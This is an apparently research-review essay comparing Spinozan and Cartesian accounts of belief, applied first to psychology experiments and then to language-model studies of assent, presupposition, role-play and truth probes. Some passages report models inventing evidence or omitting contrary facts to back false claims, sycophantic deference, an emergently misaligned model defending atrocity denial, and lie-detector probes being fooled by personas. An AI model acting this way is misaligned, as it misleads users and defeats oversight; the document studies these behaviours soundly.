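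The results fit the competing-ideas account better. People have a strong idea that soap is inedible but no ideas about twyrins, so on that account we should expect Gilbert's results to differ from Richter's.

Richter and colleagues reject the Cartesian account too. They argue that to understand a sentence, a reader must build a mental model of the situation it describes, which requires checking the sentence against background knowledge. They cite an experiment by Murray Singer in which people read "Dorothy poured the bucket of water on the bonfire. The fire grew hotter." Afterwards, these readers were quicker to answer the question "Does water extinguish fire?", apparently because they had already recalled the fact that made the story strange. If checking is part of understanding, there may be no stage at which people have understood a claim but not yet begun to assess it.

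### Whether people can remain undecided

Peters describes three experiments that bear on whether people can understand a claim and remain undecided about it, as the Cartesian account predicts.

In the first, Hasson and colleagues showed people a face and a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best". The researchers labelled the statement true or false, or left it unlabelled. A string of letters then appeared for a quarter of a second, and participants said whether it was an English word. They recognised "optimist" faster after a statement labelled true than after an unlabelled or false one. If people automatically accepted unlabelled statements, they should have recognised the word just as fast after those as after statements labelled true. But Mandelbaum treats belief as a matter of degree, so a Spinozan could say that people believed the unlabelled statements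 less firmly.

Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) tested a different prediction. If people tag only false claims, as in the second library, they should remember especially well which claims came from a liar. Participants read statements from three fictitious men. Hans always told the truth, Paul never did, and Fritz was right half the time. Participants who knew this beforehand remembered equally well which statements came from Hans and which from Paul, but were much worse at remembering which came from Fritz. A habit of answering "true" could not produce this pattern by itself.

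Nadarevic and Erdfelder's results suggest that people mark some claims as true and others as false, and leave some unmarked. A Spinozan could reply that participants had time to endorse Hans's statements deliberately. Peters points out that this doesn't explain the poor memory for Fritz, since a Spinozan would expect people to have accepted his statements too. People may simply pay less attention to a source whose statements could be either true or false. Remembering who said something is also only indirect evidence of whether one believed it.

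The third experiment tests the response-bias explanation, that people tend to answer "true" when they have to choose but don't necessarily believe it. Street and Kingstone (2016) showed participants videos of people who were lying or telling the truth, followed by the label "Truth" or "Lie", and sometimes interrupted them with a tone. Participants who later had to choose between the two labels showed a bias towards truth, but those who could also answer "unsure" did not.

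Response bias probably explains some of the evidence for Spinoza's view, but not all of it. It weakens the evidence from Gilbert's smiling-face experiment, which offered only two answers. It is less of a problem for the invented-word experiment, where the asymmetry appeared even though students could answer "no information", and it can't explain the prison terms.

### Repetition, trust and brain damage

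People tend to judge statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Pantazi and colleagues think participants in their experiments may have done something similar, relying on how familiar a statement felt or how easily they could process it when they couldn't remember its label. The illusory truth effect is weaker when a test contains only statements people have seen before, so people seem partly to compare old statements with new ones. Automatic acceptance doesn't explain why the other statements in a test matter.

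Even a question can influence what people believe, although it is not an assertion. Pantazi and colleagues describe research by Klaus Fiedler and others in which participants answered questions such as whether a certain person was aggressive. Those who answered "no" still tended to rate the person as aggressive later. This could be a trace of an initial belief, as Mandelbaum would say, or the question could have linked the person with aggression in memory.

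Research on lie detection offers another explanation for credulity. According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, and this usually serves them well because most of what people say is honest. The theory is about when people trust speakers, so it is compatible with a Cartesian mind that can consider a claim without accepting or rejecting it but normally chooses to trust the person making it.

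Suspicion can change how people process words even when they have no time to deliberate. In an experiment by Schul and colleagues (2004), described by Richter and colleagues, participants learned to associate certain faces with true messages and others with false ones. They then saw one of these faces, followed by a pair of words, and had to classify the second word as a noun or an adjective. After a face linked to falsehood, a first word with the opposite meaning ("hollow" before "full") helped them more than one with a similar meaning. The second word came a tenth of a second after the first, so conscious reflection probably didn't cause the effect. Ruth Mayo's review, *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, concludes from such research that people also have spontaneous ways of rejecting information.

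The best evidence for a separate rejection system might come from people with brain damage. Asp and colleagues (2012) found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, were unusually likely to believe misleading advertisements, which fits Mandelbaum's prediction about brain damage. But damage to this region also impairs decision-making more generally, so these patients may be credulous without having lost a component used only to reject claims.

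### Automatic acceptance or a default?

The experiments support a default toward belief that depends on context and prior knowledge. People often end up treating a claim as true when they know nothing that contradicts it, especially if it is part of a coherent story and they have to remember separately that it was false. When they have relevant knowledge, they can reject a false claim quickly and without trying. They can also lean toward disbelief when they are distrustful or the claim is implausible.

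The experiments can't rule out the strongest Spinozan view, that people accept every claim for an instant, because such a brief belief might leave nothing for these methods to detect. But they also give little reason to think such beliefs exist. The main evidence for them was Gilbert's asymmetry, which is weaker or absent when researchers use claims that people can check against what they know.

Much of the evidence that people believe claims as they understand them may instead reflect how they remember those claims later. A language model that relies on a claim labeled false may likewise have accepted the claim when reading it, or may have failed to use the label later. Training the model to doubt what it reads would address the first fault, but the second might need only a better way of keeping the label connected to the claim.

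### Designs that could carry over to models

Several of these experiments don't need distraction, which has no clear counterpart in a model. The crime reports are probably the most useful, because they measure whether a claim influences a decision and not just whether the reader calls it true. A model could read a report in which some sentences are marked as false and then recommend a prison term. Experimenters could compare the terms it recommends when the false sentences make the crime seem worse, when they make it seem milder and when they are left out. They could also put the same sentences in a story or a list, and vary how far the labels are from them, which would help show whether the model loses track of the labels.

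The invented-word experiment would be easy to adapt for language models, provided the new version kept all four possible answers and the statements that participants had never seen. Experimenters should also test claims that the model can already classify correctly as true or false, since people respond very differently to those than to invented claims. They could also vary how plausible the invented claims are. A model that treated all of them as true would look more Spinozan than people do.

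Hasson's word-recognition task and Richter's spelling task are useful because neither requires judging whether a claim is true. Researchers could measure the probability a model assigns to the word "optimist" after a statement labelled true, labelled false or left unlabelled. They could also ask the model whether the last word of a sentence is spelled correctly, and check whether "yes" becomes less probable when the sentence is false. A drop in that probability would show that the model had registered the falsehood without being asked about it, but not that it had rejected the claim, meaning that it would not rely on it.

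Experimenters can also collect far more data from models. Gilbert's students each saw two interrupted false statements, whereas a model can answer thousands of questions, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. But experimenters would need to invent new words and animals, because twyrins and glarks have been in the psychological literature since 1990, and a model may have learned from its training data how people responded to them.

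## How models treat claims that are asserted, supposed, quoted or presupposed

The simplest way to find out whether a model accepts a claim is to ask it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure of belief, the Minimal Assent Connection, on this idea. A model minimally assents to a claim if it is likely enough to answer "yes" when asked "Is it the case that…?"

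The probability of "yes" would be too low a measure by itself, because a model may also say "indeed", or avoid the question. Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, as(*p*), and of all the ways of disagreeing, ds(*p*). They define the model's degree of belief in a claim *p* as

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Suppose someone asks a model whether London is the capital of France, and it gives a probability of 0.06 to agreeing, 0.54 to disagreeing and 0.40 to replies like "I can't discuss that". Hofweber and colleagues count only the first two, so the model's degree of belief is 0.06/0.60, or 0.1. They also exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that it is", so that they can ask separately whether the confidence a model expresses matches its degree of belief.

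They don't think that every model with such a number has beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef at a French restaurant. Pretraining shapes a model's internal states to predict text, and a state that represents a falsehood can do that well if the text is false too. Finetuning that rewards truthful answers gives those states a further purpose, so on this view a model finetuned this way may have beliefs even though one that has only been pretrained generally doesn't.

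The measure covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and they accept that it fails for a model that can lie. It also depends on the rest of the prompt, since a model may be answering "yes" within a supposition. The formula gives a number for any model that answers questions, however the model arrives at its answers, so it could show that a model assents but not whether a separate step produced the assent.

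### Whether a model's answer is an assertion

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think there is a serious case that a chatbot's "yes" asserts something, though some philosophers doubt it. Chatbots defend what they have said, avoid contradicting it and withdraw it when shown that it is wrong. They also seem to use words for different purposes, such as asking, warning, quoting and pretending. People complain about a falsehood in a chatbot's answer but not in a story they asked it to write, which makes sense only if the answer presents something as fact.

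Critics object that chatbots don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, and can't keep track of what their listeners think. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn add that a speaker who asserts something must have something to lose by being wrong. They imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting bad readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it. They think the same is true of current chatbots.

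Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" The toddler has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and only partly, so they call the answer a proto-assertion. They think chatbots make proto-assertions too. We can measure whether a chatbot defends a claim, stays consistent with it or retracts it, and these behaviors come close to endorsement.

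### Moore's paradox

Models' judgments seem to reflect what an assertion commits a speaker to. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Moore's paradox in 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. They took 200 everyday statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one a coherent ending ("but that's okay"), a Moorean ending ("but I don't believe that") and a contradictory ending ("but it isn't"). The models had to judge whether each result made sense as a sincere statement by an imaginary speaker. Overall, they accepted the coherent sentences most often, then the Moorean sentences, then the contradictions, which is the order in which people rank them.

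When Zheng and colleagues reworded the sentences, or inserted other material between the two halves, no family of models accepted them more often on average. This suggests that the models had not simply memorised that "but I don't believe that" sounds odd. Zheng and colleagues then kept the words but moved Robin to a classroom, where a teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The table gives the change in acceptance, in percentage points, from the sincere statement to the classroom version.

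| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence, first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

"It's my turn" isn't on Robin's worksheet, so she is asserting it, and being in a classroom doesn't excuse her. The models mostly treated it that way. When they answered without reasoning, the classroom setting made them somewhat more lenient about everything, but not by enough to explain a rise of 40 points, so they were distinguishing quoted claims from asserted ones.

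Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. The models rated how likely a speaker, Robin, was to say each of four sentences in 12 situations. In one, she has good evidence for a claim but a feeling makes her believe the opposite, like someone who has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk and still expects it to give way. Nearly all the models rated her more likely to say what she believed than what her evidence supported. For most models, this result fits the rule "assert only what you believe" better than "assert only what your evidence justifies".

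The models then did the reverse, rating how likely each situation was after Robin had said a given sentence. If they were reasoning about the speaker, a Moorean sentence should have made them consider only the situations in which they expected her to say it. Without reasoning, they wrongly considered 2 to 34 per cent of the other situations, depending on the model family. With reasoning, they wrongly considered 27 to 58 per cent.

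Their written reasoning suggests that the judgements come instead from a rule about assertion. Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their traces. When the sentence had no context, the models went straight from a rule about assertion to rejecting the sentence in 70 per cent of all traces, and they never worked out what Robin could say from her evidence and beliefs. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but here it agrees with the ratings.

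None of this requires an assent step. A model can classify Robin's sentence as odd without accepting or rejecting that the side gate is closed, and it cannot determine whether the gate is closed. The experiment varies what Robin believes and does, but not what the model takes to be true. A test of whether models apply the belief rule to their own statements as well as Robin's would be more relevant to honesty training.

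### Reports of belief

A user who says "I believe that London is the capital of France" reports a belief that the model presumably doesn't share. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can distinguish a user's beliefs from their own, using questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the right answer is always yes. When X was false, models answered correctly only 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent when the false belief was someone else's. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent on true beliefs to 64.4 per cent on false ones.

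Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports on a published study of 24 models. Models released since May 2024 were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, but only 1.6 per cent less likely when the belief was attributed to someone else, as in "Mary believes that…". The models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question.

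This counts against the view that models accept whatever they read. If X is false, that affects the model's answer even though the question doesn't ask whether X is true. Similarly, Richter's readers were slow to say "yes" to a correctly spelled word after a false sentence. But those readers seemed unable to prevent the effect, while the models may just be misreading the question.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) gives good evidence that models misread questions about belief. Nguyen and Salim ran the test on ten open-weight models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models did 28 points worse on false claims than on true ones with "I believe", and 50 points worse with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they did 14 points better on false claims. This makes sense if the models treated "Do I seriously doubt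 that X?" as a question about whether the doubt was justified.

About 43 per cent of the written answers openly checked the claim. When the claim was false, the answers that checked it were right 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest. Nguyen and Salim then added a sentence telling the models that their job was not fact checking. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling the models to check facts instead lowered it to 37.2 per cent.

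Newer models aren't always better at acknowledging a user's false beliefs. With "I believe", Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged 93 per cent of them, while the more recent Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged 33 per cent. Both were right about 90 per cent of the time when asked whether a claim was true, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the gap. The sentence about fact checking raised Qwen's rate to 96 per cent, so the model could already represent the user's belief separately from the facts. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

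### False presuppositions

The question "When did London become the capital of France?" presupposes that London is the capital of France without asserting it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) put about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions and requests. Each claim came in five versions, ranging from a neutral question, through a tentative suggestion that the claim was true, to a demand for an article with citations supporting it. Another model judged whether each response agreed with the claim.

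With reasoning switched on, the models failed to reject 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims. Reasoning improved their overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 per cent. The models agreed more often when the wording presupposed the claim more strongly, and in the most demanding version they failed to challenge 37 to 70 per cent of false claims.

The average overstates how often a user's wording leads models to accept a claim, since it includes the neutral questions, which a model may get wrong simply because it lacks the fact. The increase from the neutral to the demanding version is more informative, but the two strongest versions ask for a report or article that supports the claim, and a debater can write one without believing the claim. An article without a warning may still mislead readers, but it is poor evidence of what the model accepts.

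Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning and responses from 240 cases in which two of the models had supported false claims. The models expressed uncertainty in 57 per cent of cases. In 43 per cent, they selected supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. They invented evidence in about 12 per cent, nearly always when the user had asked for an article. A model that leaves out contrary evidence to support a claim may well not accept the claim.

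Training models to challenge more presuppositions can make their answers to ordinary questions worse if they check presuppositions badly. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more questions with false presuppositions than users ask, and often ignore how models do on normal questions. A model that objected to everything would score well on such a benchmark but be frustrating to use.

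Models in one study corrected users who merely reported a belief, while models in the other went along with users who took a falsehood for granted. The studies used different models and claims, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, neither a general tendency to accept claims nor a general tendency to check them would explain both results. The models' view of what the user wanted probably played a part in at least one of them.

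### Judging whether other people are honest

Models can also judge statements they have no way to check, which puts them closer to the position of Gilbert's students with their invented Hopi words. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models 700 statements from court testimony, hotel reviews, opinions about friends and interviews about cheating. Levine is the author of truth-default theory. Without further help, the models classified 54.6 per cent of the statements correctly, about as well as people do, and judged 59.7 per cent of them to be true.

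This is a fairly mild truth bias. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes truth bias, which is credulity by default, from sycophancy. It cites truth-bias rates of 67 to 99 per cent for early models, and a 2025 comparison in which reasoning models averaged 59.3 per cent and other models 71.0 per cent.

Markowitz and Levine then gave the models passages from the literature on one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy stayed at about 54.5 per cent, but the share of statements judged true varied widely. It was 88.1 per cent for models given passages on truth-default theory and 32.2 per cent for those given passages on the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that others could check.

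A few pages of psychology shouldn't so easily produce a bias towards disbelief if understanding a statement made a model believe it. The simpler explanation is that models have a policy for cases in which they can't tell whether a speaker is honest, and that the prompt can change this policy. A Spinozan could still answer that the passages only encourage the model to reject statements after accepting them. The experiment also didn't test whether models relied on what a speaker said, for example when recommending a prison term, which would be stronger evidence of belief than calling the speaker honest.

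### Three explanations of the same answer

If a user asks, "Since London is the capital of France, where should I look for the embassies?" and the model answers, "In London", it may have an assent step that accepted the premise. It may instead have learned a rule to answer questions without challenging their premises, or it may represent Paris as the capital and be deferring to the user.

If a model says that the Thames runs through the French capital, that is weak evidence that it has accepted a user's claim that London is the capital. It could give the same answer because it was keeping to the terms of the conversation or avoiding disagreement with the user. The experimenter could attribute the claim to a stranger whom the user distrusts. If the model then treated Paris as the capital, its earlier answer would look like deference to the user, but an assent step could also give less weight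 to an unreliable source. Unusual wording can reveal that a model is repeating a memorised phrase, but the models in the Moore experiment apparently followed a general rule that still applied after rewording.

Experimenters can rule out crude versions of each explanation this way, but a more flexible version can usually fit the same answers. Gilbert faced the same problem with people and tried to interrupt them before they finished judging. Researchers can read a model's activations at each layer before it produces a word.

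## What truth probes read inside a model

A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers hope it can show what a model takes to be true even when its answer suggests otherwise. For example, if a model goes along with a user who thinks London is the capital of France, its activations might show whether it still represents Paris as the capital.

Many later studies build on a method from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote simple statements that nobody disputes, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and labelled each one true or false. They ran each statement through a model and recorded the residual stream at one layer and one token, the full stop. Because the full stop comes last, its vector can carry information about the whole statement. They then used logistic regression to find a direction θ that separates the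 true statements from the false ones:

*p*(true) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−θ·*x*</sup>)

Here *x* is the recorded vector minus the average of all the vectors. To get θ·*x*, the probe multiplies each number in *x* by the matching number in θ and adds up the results. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and θ was (2, −1). A statement with *x* = (1.5, 0.5) would score 2.5, so the probe would give it a 92 per cent probability of being true. A statement with *x* = (−1, 0.5) would score −2.5 and get 8 per cent.

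Logistic regression can find a misleading direction if some other feature, such as the topic, overlaps with truth in the activations. Marks and Tegmark therefore also tried a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, whose direction θ is the average activation vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. In larger models, it was about as accurate as logistic regression at classifying statements.

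Marks and Tegmark chose to read the model's activations at the full stop after a patching experiment. A model had to label the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, and they replaced its activations, one place at a time, with those from the same statement about Toronto. Three places affected the label most: the name of the city, the full stop at the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, just before the model gave its label. They suggest that the model stores the truth of the statement at the full stop.

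The probes transferred well between topics in the two larger models tested, Llama 2 13B and 70B. Probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified over 95 per cent of statements about Spanish vocabulary. The probes detected more than how probable the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country to which the model gives the highest probability is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate probable text from improbable text did worse than chance on such statements.

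Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use the direction. They added it to the activations for false statements and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model calls the false statement TRUE as confidently as it does a true one. In the 13B model, with probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the effect was 0.85 for a mass-mean probe and 0.33 for logistic regression. So the model uses something along this direction to label statements. But a direction from the probable-text data, which classified truth poorly, still had an effect of 0.70. The experiment also measured only the label, and endorsing a claim includes relying on it. A model could call a mistranslation TRUE but not use it when translating a sentence.

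### Features that coincide with truth

Marks and Tegmark included negated statements because earlier probes had failed on them. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell and trained it on several topics. It correctly classified 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts, but only 41 per cent of their negations. When they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts reached only 53 to 60 per cent, depending on the layer.

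A score below 50 per cent means that the probe was detecting a real feature other than truth. It may have detected that "earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together, which would make it call both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" true. Marks and Tegmark found signs of such a feature in Llama 2 13B. In its early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was the reverse of the one for their negations. The two directions lined up only in later layers. This fits the idea that a model represents what a statement is about before it represents whether the statement is true. However, the lack of a common truth direction in early layers doesn't show that the model is undecided there.

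Adding negations removes one confusion, but others remain. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points out that a model's activations usually have more dimensions than the probe has training examples, so many directions fit the data equally well. The training statements also have to be uncontroversial, so the true ones tend to be widely believed and easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark accept that their experiments can't distinguish truth from these properties.

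A model may develop a truth direction because the direction helps it predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a very small transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. If large models learn the distinction for the same reason, the direction may partly reflect how reliable the surrounding text is. A conversation full of falsehoods could then change a probe's reading for a claim without changing the facts the model has stored.

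Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a truth probe's reading of a statement changes with earlier sentences that support or contradict it, but often also with sentences that should make no difference. They also found that moving a premise along the truth direction affected where the model placed the conclusion. This is better evidence that the model relies on that direction than a TRUE label is, because the model seems to use the truth value of one statement to work out that of another.

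### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to output. They propose four standards for calling such a tag a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the tag is usually right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
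- **Coherence:** "The cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same tag as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and the opposite tag from its negation.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read the tag in the same way whatever the topic. If the direction for "true" were reversed for some topics, this would count as a different way of reading it.
- **Use:** the tag influences what the model does. If experimenters push "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

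The uniformity standard is close to the generality test, and the use standard is close to what it means for a model to endorse a claim. But a tag could meet all four standards without a separate assent step. The model might compute the tag while understanding the sentence, as Spinoza would expect, or add it afterwards, as Descartes would. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how stable a belief must be over a conversation.

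### Historical personas

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say things that it would deny as an ordinary assistant. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a persona changes what a truth probe reads. They used ten historical figures and five typical characters from a period, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they compared two kinds of false statement on similar topics. The persona would have accepted the "era-believed" statements, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and rejected the "era-false" ones.

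They created personas with a prompt, with up to 32 biographical questions and answers, or by finetuning on 300 answers in character. They also used Open Character Training, a more intensive method that trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview, and then to describe itself as that character. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

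The probe scored each statement at its last token, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues also used two behavioural tests from research on implanted beliefs. They inserted a false claim as if the model had said it, then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

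| | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Finetuned personas identified themselves as the character 98 per cent of the time, but their probe readings hardly changed. They usually gave up the claim when challenged, often while staying in character. They defended 65 per cent of claims that were true and that the persona would have accepted, so they weren't giving way to every challenge.

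The gap between character training (+0.12) and emergent misalignment (+0.28) is probably smaller than it looks. The first figure comes from layer 30 and the second from layer 56, where character training reached +0.20. Layer 56 is more trustworthy because the probe was trained on plain text and did no better than chance on chat-format statements at layers 24 to 30. The figures also measure slightly different things, since those for character training are how much further era-believed statements moved than era-false ones, while the +0.28 is the full shift for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

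The probe readings and the behaviour didn't always match. The 56 per cent figure covers 13 topics, and the misaligned model defended false claims at high rates on all of them, including ordinary facts, where the readings barely changed. The finetuned personas were more likely to defend statements with higher readings, but the relationship was weak. They defended about 7 per cent of statements with readings one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above.

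Persona prompts alone lowered the probe scores of every kind of statement, including true ones. For all 15 personas, though, scores fell less for falsehoods that people of the persona's era believed than for falsehoods they rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues call this selective protection, but it doesn't mean that the model came to represent errors such as Darwin's as true.

Much of this protection had little to do with the particular persona. With 32 facts from the persona's own biography, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood was 0.88 on the probe's raw scale. The gap was 0.67 with facts from other personas' biographies and about 0.35 with facts from an encyclopedia. On a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, only the persona's own biography produced a positive gap.

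The model also seems to represent what people of the period believed separately from what is true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones. It was 95 per cent accurate, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). The second direction could represent the persona's opinions. But the probe may just detect whether a mistake is famous or made up, because the era-believed statements are mostly well-known discarded theories and the era-false ones include invented events.

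### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report much larger changes. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and trained a probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They summarised its readings as a margin:

margin = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [φ(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup>) − φ(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup>)]

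Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question *q*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup> and *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup> are the correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, which means the probe now rates the wrong answer as more factual.

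After a user announced that it was "opposite day" and two examples of reversed answers followed, the margin became negative. The probe scored false answers about basic science above true ones, though the model had presumably not forgotten any science. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting which answer was appropriate. In ordinary conversations the appropriate answer is the true one, so the original training data could not separate truth from appropriateness.

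They therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, so that it had to find a direction that worked in both. Then they replayed longer conversations in which the model claims to be conscious, or talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic.

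The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on general questions was still 95 per cent after each conversation, but it fell from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras and from 86 to 36 per cent on questions about consciousness. The chakra results are easier to interpret, because the consciousness questions are based on the assumption that the model has no experiences, which some philosophers would dispute.

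The model had probably not been persuaded, since the readings reversed even when it merely processed a script that another model had written. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes reflect the role the model is playing, not a lasting change in its beliefs.

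The readings changed much less when a user explicitly asked for a story. After the model supplied a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its readings for questions about the story changed very little. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious, but still much less than in the conversations. So a text's topic and content are not enough to reverse the readings. It seems to matter whether the model makes the claims in its own voice, just as an author who writes a character saying that London is the capital of France is not personally claiming it.

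### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies involve role-play, but the probe's readings for false claims stayed low in one and reversed in the other. The studies differ in several ways.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Position of the reading | Last token of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn |
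| Claims | What a historical persona would have believed | Topics discussed in the conversation |
| Context | A prompt or up to 32 short biographical answers | Several turns of role-play on the topic |

It matters in principle whether a probe reads a statement in the user's turn or the model's, because a model need not agree with a user who says that aether carries light, but it has asserted something once it answers "Yes". However, Sturgeon and colleagues' results changed little when they scored the statements in the model's turn instead. The type of claim also can't explain by itself why their results disagree with Lampinen's. Lampinen's readings reversed only for claims related to the conversation, but the aether is just as relevant to a conversation with Darwin.

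The most likely explanation is the difference in context. Lampinen's model had argued for several turns in favor of the claims it was then asked about, while the biographical answers in Sturgeon's experiment only established who the character was. This is still a guess, because the two studies also used different models and probes. Researchers could test it by having a model play Darwin and defend the aether for ten turns, taking probe readings at both positions after each turn.

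Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes with a third design in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected false answers that models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and true answers that the same models gave as ordinary assistants. They placed both answers after the same persona prompt so that probes couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart. They then measured how often a probe scored a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect and 0 means the probe always scored the false answer higher.

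On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain statements, as in Marks and Tegmark's work, scored 0.61, and one trained on statements in chat format scored 0.89. Von Klinski and colleagues then added cases in which the prompt tells the model to answer every question wrongly, so that true answers were both improbable and against instructions, and the resulting probe scored 0.98. The activations must therefore still contain information about the answer the ordinary assistant would give, even just after the model has spoken as a flat-earther.

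This training resembles Lampinen's use of opposite day, but Lampinen's probe still reversed on questions about the conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues studied only single exchanges, so their probe may also reverse in longer conversations. If it did not, Lampinen's reversals would probably come from a fault in Lampinen's probe rather than a change in how the model represents truth.

### Truth, assent or the expected answer

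The probes trained only on ordinary true and false statements often seem to detect which answer fits the context. Opposite day is one example. Von Klinski and colleagues give another, in which the model had to answer questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this rule and the false one, "[11]", followed it. The plain-statement probe scored 0.07 and the chat version 0.11, so both nearly always rated the false answer as truer.

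A probe might instead track the speaker's view. This would explain why the readings alternated in the argument about consciousness, but not why they stayed low for Darwin's errors. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the idea with characters who privately held a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and might or might not express it. Three of the nine earlier probes they list still ranked the true answer above the false one every time. The plain-statement probe scored only 0.62, so it may partly track the character's belief.

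The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on disobedient truths is the most likely to read truth, or at least what the ordinary assistant would call true. It got perfect scores on their tests of whether a probe confuses truth with obedience, probability or the character's belief, but they had designed its training data to rule out those confusions. It may still confuse truth with something else, since a different probe on Gemma 4 31B scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

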